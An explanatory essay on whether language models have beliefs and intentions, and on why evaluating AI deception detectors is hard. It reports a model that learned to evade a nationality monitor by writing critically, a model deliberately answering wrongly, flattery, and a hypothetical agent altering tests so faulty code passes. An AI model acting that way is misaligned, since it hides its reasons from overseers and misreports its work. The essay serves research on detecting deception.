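Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor has made a category mistake, because the university is the way these places are organised, not another building. A dispositionalist would say that a researcher makes the same mistake by observing what a model does in many situations and then looking for an activation that is the belief. On this view, a belief includes responses to inputs that nobody will ever give, so it can't be an activation that occurs once,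 on one input.

An inner state can still underlie the pattern. A sugar cube's solubility is not a part of the cube, but the cube's molecular structure explains why it dissolves, and a chemist who knew the structure could predict this without testing it in water. In a neural network, the weights underlie all the dispositions, and activations can also underlie shorter-lived ones. If a user mentions that the last train leaves at midnight, the activations over that sentence can affect everything the model writes later in the conversation, as well as how it would answer questions the user never asks.

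An activation can also indicate a belief without underlying it, as a rash indicates measles. A dispositionalist can use $\theta$ as an indicator of this kind, but needs evidence that high scores correlate with the right pattern of behaviour, including in kinds of situation the sample did not cover.

Representationalists and dispositionalists can disagree when the score does not match the model's behaviour. Suppose that "the bridge is closed" gets a high score but the model always plans routes across the bridge, whatever the user wants. A representationalist could say that the model believes the bridge is closed but that something prevents it from using the belief. A dispositionalist would conclude that the model does not believe this and that $\theta$ is a poor indicator. A single false statement would not cause this disagreement, because a dispositionalist also accepts that people can say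 what they do not believe. For example, someone who believes the bridge is closed may lie to her guests that it is open, but she will still drive home by another road.

Behaviour may also fail to determine exactly what someone believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of somebody who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Many such beliefs would lead him to do the same things, and there may be no fact about which of them he has. If so, a researcher who looked in his brain for the exact content of the belief would be trying to settle something indeterminate.

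### Four conditions for belief

In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them. The researcher could design a finite test of $\theta$ for each one:

| Condition | What it requires | A finite test |
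|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beliefs are generally true, and their truth explains the system's success | Score 1,000 new claims on subjects the model handles well, and check that true ones score higher |
| Coherence | Beliefs fit together | Check that each claim and its negation get opposite scores, and that "A and B" scores high only if both parts do |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks beliefs on every subject | Fix $\theta$ using cities, then test it on 20 other subjects |
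| Use | Beliefs guide behaviour | Lower the score for "the bridge is closed" and see whether the model starts to plan routes across it |

Each condition applies to more cases than its test covers. If $\theta$ worked on 20 subjects drawn at random, the researcher could say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 14% of subjects. Even that bound assumes random sampling, and in practice she would choose subjects that came to mind. Coherence is harder to check, because claims that agree in pairs may still conflict as a group, as "Ann is taller than Beth", "Beth is taller than Cara" and "Cara is taller than Ann" do. Among 1,000 claims there are more than 166 million groups of three, and larger groups can conflict too.

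No human being meets these conditions perfectly, so researchers must also decide how closely a network has to meet them. Friedman and Duede read some of the work on truth directions as evidence that models meet the accuracy and uniformity conditions, though truth probes have failed on several kinds of text. There is less evidence that models meet the use condition. Goldstein and Levinstein think it unclear whether internal representations guide a model's behaviour consistently enough across prompts to count as beliefs.

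### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers calls the project of working out a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from its internal workings "propositional interpretability". The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of these attitudes. While a model plays chess, for example, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 0.8 confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

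A log of what a system represents must record whole propositions, not just individual concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". It must also record whether the system believes each proposition, has it as a goal or takes some other attitude to it.

#### Occurrent and dispositional beliefs

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief. They call a thought occurrent when it is active at the moment. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. On this view, even a complete record of a model's activations during a chess game would leave out almost all of its beliefs about unrelated subjects.

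Researchers have tried to change dispositional beliefs directly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located a middle layer that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model wrote "Rome" instead. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But other researchers found that such edits work in one direction only: given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit produced some of the tendencies that make up the belief but not others. A dispositionalist could call this a borderline case, while a representationalist would ask whether the model stores the same fact in more than one place.

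#### Infinitely many beliefs

Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or Lima is in Chile, and endlessly many other statements of this form. People also seem to believe many things they have never thought about, such as that no giraffe has been mayor of Lyon. A finite network can't have a separate state for each of these beliefs, so representationalists usually say that a system stores some beliefs and can readily derive the rest. Which beliefs it has then depends on what it is disposed to infer.

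Chalmers suggests limiting the log to occurrent attitudes, or to the most significant ones, or letting people search it for attitudes that meet some criterion. A search avoids having to list infinitely many attitudes, but someone has to think of what to search for, so an auditor who never asks whether a model believes it is being tested would not find out.

Existing methods are still far from producing a log. A probe needs labelled examples for each proposition, and probes mostly find belief-like states because researchers seldom have independent labels for a model's goals. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made probing more flexible by training separate probes to find names and countries, and another to identify which name went with which country. This let them decode new combinations such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders need no list of propositions, but their latents mostly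 correspond to single concepts, and some may not correspond to concepts at all. For example, one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers points out that a person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the latent may track a trait of the model rather than something it is thinking about.

Some philosophers deny that a language model has a mind, and if they are right, it has no beliefs to log. Chalmers proposes logging attitudes in a broader sense, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This avoids the dispute and may be enough to explain much of what a model does. It helps less with deception, which requires much more than a thermostat has.

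### Belief or acceptance?

Even a state that met all four conditions might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede compare belief with acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. A person accepts a claim when she treats it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not she believes it. For example, a hiker who thinks the last bus leaves at half past nine may plan her day as if it left at nine. The claim she accepts guides her behaviour and has to fit with her other plans, just as a belief would.

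Beliefs change with evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. If a friend offers to drive her home, the hiker will stop treating nine o'clock as a deadline, although she has learned nothing new about the bus.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect this difference. Probes are usually trained on true and false statements, with no variation in what would happen if the model got one wrong. Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with a model's behaviour and vary the prompts, the tools it can use, the conversation history and its training. Their approach is modelled on a 2017 neuroscience article by John Krakauer and colleagues. One of its examples is research on fish that find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Neuroscientists had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole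 body. Researchers who watched the fish hunt learned that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey disturb only a small part of the field. When they used narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

The fish example supports studying behaviour first, but not studying behaviour alone, because the researchers still had to record from the brain to find the mechanism. The same is true of acceptance. Suppose a maintenance record says that a circuit is switched off, and a user asks a model for advice about changing a lampshade in one prompt and touching a bare wire in another. In the second case, the model tells the user to check again. It may still believe that the circuit is off but be cautious because a mistake could kill somebody, or it may have stopped treating the claim as settled. The advice is the same in both cases,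 but if $\theta$ is a good indicator of belief, its score for "the circuit is off" could help to distinguish them. Friedman and Duede's criticism applies more to the data researchers have used to train and test probes than to the practice of examining internal states. They acknowledge that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to find out whether models have beliefs if representationalism is true, because researchers have less behavioural evidence about models than about humans but have "perfect internal access" to models. Friedman and Duede quote this passage and doubt that such access is necessary or sufficient, at least for desire.

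Researchers have perfect access to the numbers inside a model, but what those numbers represent is in dispute. In one respect, researchers have far more behavioural evidence about models than about people, since they can put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times and change one word each time. But this evidence lacks variety, because most of the behaviour is text.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs is that slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. They offer two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case evidence from one conversation would be of little use in the next. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers, some of which might be lies. If a claim's internal score stayed the same while the model's answers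 about it varied, that would favour the second reply.

### Looking for an intention

An intention does more than represent a future event. Somebody who intends to take the nine o'clock train on Friday stops debating which train to take, avoids arranging anything that would clash with it, and works out how to get to the station. Friedman and Duede discuss an attempt by Williams to find states with such features in language models. The five features on the list also go back to Bratman: an intention has the function of making the world fit its content, can concern the distant future, can be abstract enough for many different actions to satisfy it, involves commitment, and forms part of a larger system of plans.

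Williams considered two candidates. The first is the function vector. To obtain one, researchers take the attention heads that matter most for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, average each head's output, and add the averages. Inserting this vector into another run can make the model perform the task. The second candidate is a kind of feature that directly raises the probability of particular words. For instance, when a model writes a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word can be active before the second line begins and can influence the words that lead up to it.

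Both candidates fit the first three features fairly well. They help bring about what they represent, they can be abstract, and they can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. Commitment and planning are more doubtful. A model that is going to end its line with "hat" may also have "cat" active, and "cat" continues to affect how it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they differ from human ones.

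Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan in reserve and let it shape how they carry out the first. A traveller who has decided to take the train might still choose a hotel near the bus station. This is a fair point about people, but applying it to the model requires further evidence. The activity of "cat" might be a fallback, or the model might simply not have settled on a word yet. A researcher could suppress "hat" halfway through the line and see whether the model steers the rest towards "cat". She could also check whether "cat" loses its influence when keeping it available would spoil the line, as a sensible fallback should.

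Systems that use a language model for long tasks provide other evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents often write a plan as a list of steps and follow it, revising it when a test fails. They are cautious about this evidence because the goals come from the user's instructions and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. As in the simulated village, the best candidate for the intention may be the written list.

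### Could internal evidence be unnecessary, or insufficient?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can do things like answer questions and make suggestions. According to Friedman and Duede, they also claim that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering its mental states. They imagine a module, named after Noam Chomsky, that constrains a brain's behaviour without taking part in the firing of its neurons. Recording only neural activity would never reveal the module, even though it would be impossible to explain the brain's behaviour without it.

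The claim that internal evidence is not necessary is easy to accept, since people knew about one another's beliefs long before anyone had seen a neuron. The argument from an imaginary module is weaker for language models, because everything that affects a network's output passes through its inputs, weights and activations, and a complete record of these would leave no module hidden. In a larger system, relevant information can lie outside the network, as with the text file that stores a villager's goals. Internal evidence could also be insufficient because the content of a state may depend on its history and surroundings.

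In 1981 Ned Block gave the best-known argument for looking inside a system to decide whether it thinks. He described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast table prepared in advance. The machine could sound as intelligent as the people who wrote the table, up to the length of conversation the table covers, but it only finds the right entry. Most people conclude that the machine itself is not intelligent. If they are right, two systems can behave identically in conversation although only one of them thinks, and an observer has to know how they work to tell which.

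Block's machine is a problem for views on which behaviour alone settles what a system believes. A dispositionalist can avoid the problem by counting tendencies to reason in certain ways among the dispositions that make up a belief, since the machine looks up its responses in a table without reasoning. What a system believes then depends partly on its inner workings, but no particular internal state has to have a particular content.

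Nobody could build the full table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of only 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But as Smith and colleagues point out, a system could rely partly on stored answers. A model might have memorised its replies to common questions about safety and work out its replies to unusual ones. Its behaviour on the common questions would not show that those replies were memorised, but its activations might.

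### Labelling examples of deception

To test a deception detector, a researcher needs examples she can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that no such examples exist for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. They define it as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. Applying this definition requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

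#### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues want a detector for deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks someone else believes. A poker player's bluff is deception of this kind, because she would play differently if she thought her opponent had seen her cards. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead when threatened, but neither needs any idea of what the other animal thinks. Many models that researchers have trained to misbehave may be closer to the opossum. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it may simply have learned a response to the name.

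Intentions are harder to identify when the behaviour looks clever. In a 2025 experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications, and its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have worked out how to conceal its reasons, or only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

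One way to find out is to change what the audience seems to know. A dog that whines at the door so it can play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the more likely explanation. For the loan model, a researcher could remove the monitor or tell the model that the monitor now looks for a critical tone. If the model is following a strategy, its behaviour should change with the monitor, provided it understands and believes what the researcher tells it.

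#### Role-play

Developers train most chatbots to be honest, so researchers often induce deception by giving a model a role to play. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and wants to hide an incident. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes the agent's posture and steady gaze, then has him say that everything is safe. MASK would count this as dishonest. But the model was writing something much like a scene from a novel, and novelists don't deceive their readers by writing characters who lie.

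Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asked to guess the job of whoever had written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The researchers admit that this is not conclusive, because a model may not doubt a situation until somebody asks about it.

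Another test relied on the fact that models resist helping with weapons. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If the model can normally answer the question, a wrong answer seems like a lie. But Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so these answers were probably not attempts to deceive the user.

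#### Changed beliefs

Researchers usually establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. When they later told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it usually still said it was Qwen. By contrast, it almost always dropped the characters assigned to it by prompts from the MASK benchmark. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it was not lying.

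They also considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions. As evidence against this, they report that Gemini did return to its own identity when the original instruction was to pretend to be Qwen. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but does not clearly cancel the statement "You are Qwen". An obedient model with unchanged beliefs might have behaved the same way.

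If we know two of the three things an agent believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. A hungry dog wants food, so when it runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it thinks there is food there. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its beliefs and its desires. In a plain conversation, its only actions are statements, so if it contradicts itself, we may have no other evidence of which statement it believes.

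### Two levels of description

Even if the labels are correct, there may be nothing inside the model for a detector to find. "It is trying to mislead the user" describes a model in terms of beliefs and goals, while "this layer adds that vector" describes a step in a computation. The two kinds of description sometimes match closely. In several chat models, for example, researchers have found a direction that controls whether the model refuses a request, so a statement about a decision corresponds to a statement about one variable. Other descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals may not have such a simple counterpart.

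Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. As with the adding machine, no part of the program has to represent this pattern, because the program searches through possible moves from scratch each turn and a discovered attack often turns out to be best. A model's deceptions could likewise each come from a separate calculation, with no common state for a probe to detect.

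How closely beliefs and intentions match internal states is an empirical question, which researchers should ask separately about each kind of belief, intention or behavior. Refusal has a fairly simple basis. Deception might have one too, or it might consist of simpler abilities that each have one, such as keeping track of what the user knows. Even in the chess program, a researcher could find a state that represents the position of each piece. The model must compute each deception, so the cause is somewhere inside it, but knowing this does not help anyone build a detector if the cause is the whole network.

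### Using a detector without a theory of belief

A detector can be useful without finding deception itself. Smith and colleagues observe that questioning suspects works, as far as it does, because people are more likely to feel stress when they lie, although someone can lie without stress. Similarly, $\theta$ might help catch a dishonest model whether it was the model's belief, part of that belief, or only something that usually accompanied it. A detector's usefulness depends on how reliably the sign it detects accompanies deception in the situations where people will use it.

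Researchers have tried several ways around the labelling problem. One is to look for statements that a model knows to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. But this still requires researchers to know what the model believes, and fiction and role-play also contain such statements. Another is to treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of intent, which is convincing when the model states a plan to deceive. However, a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise deceptive language, and could miss a model that plans without writing anything down. A third is to train a false belief into a model, but checking whether the training worked again requires researchers to know what the model believes.

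Researchers can use games to test a lie detector without deciding which statements are lies. Suppose two copies of a model play a game in which bluffing helps, and each wins half the time. The researcher then gives one of them the detector's output. If that player wins 550 of the next 1,000 games, about three standard errors above the 500 expected by chance, the output has given it useful information. Smith and colleagues warn that the detector may have learned something peculiar to the game. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly werewolves and must mislead the others, so a detector could do well just by recognising who the werewolves are.

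They also recommend studying agents that take actions, since an agent can do something that contradicts what it says. Suppose reviewers find that a model altered a test to make faulty code pass in 30 of 100 coding sessions flagged by a detector, but in only one of 100 sessions chosen at random. The detector would be worth using whatever beliefs turn out to be. But this evidence only covers misconduct that reviewers can recognise. A company would want to know how the detector performs on deception that reviewers miss before withdrawing a model because of its warning alone, and the company has no labels for those cases.
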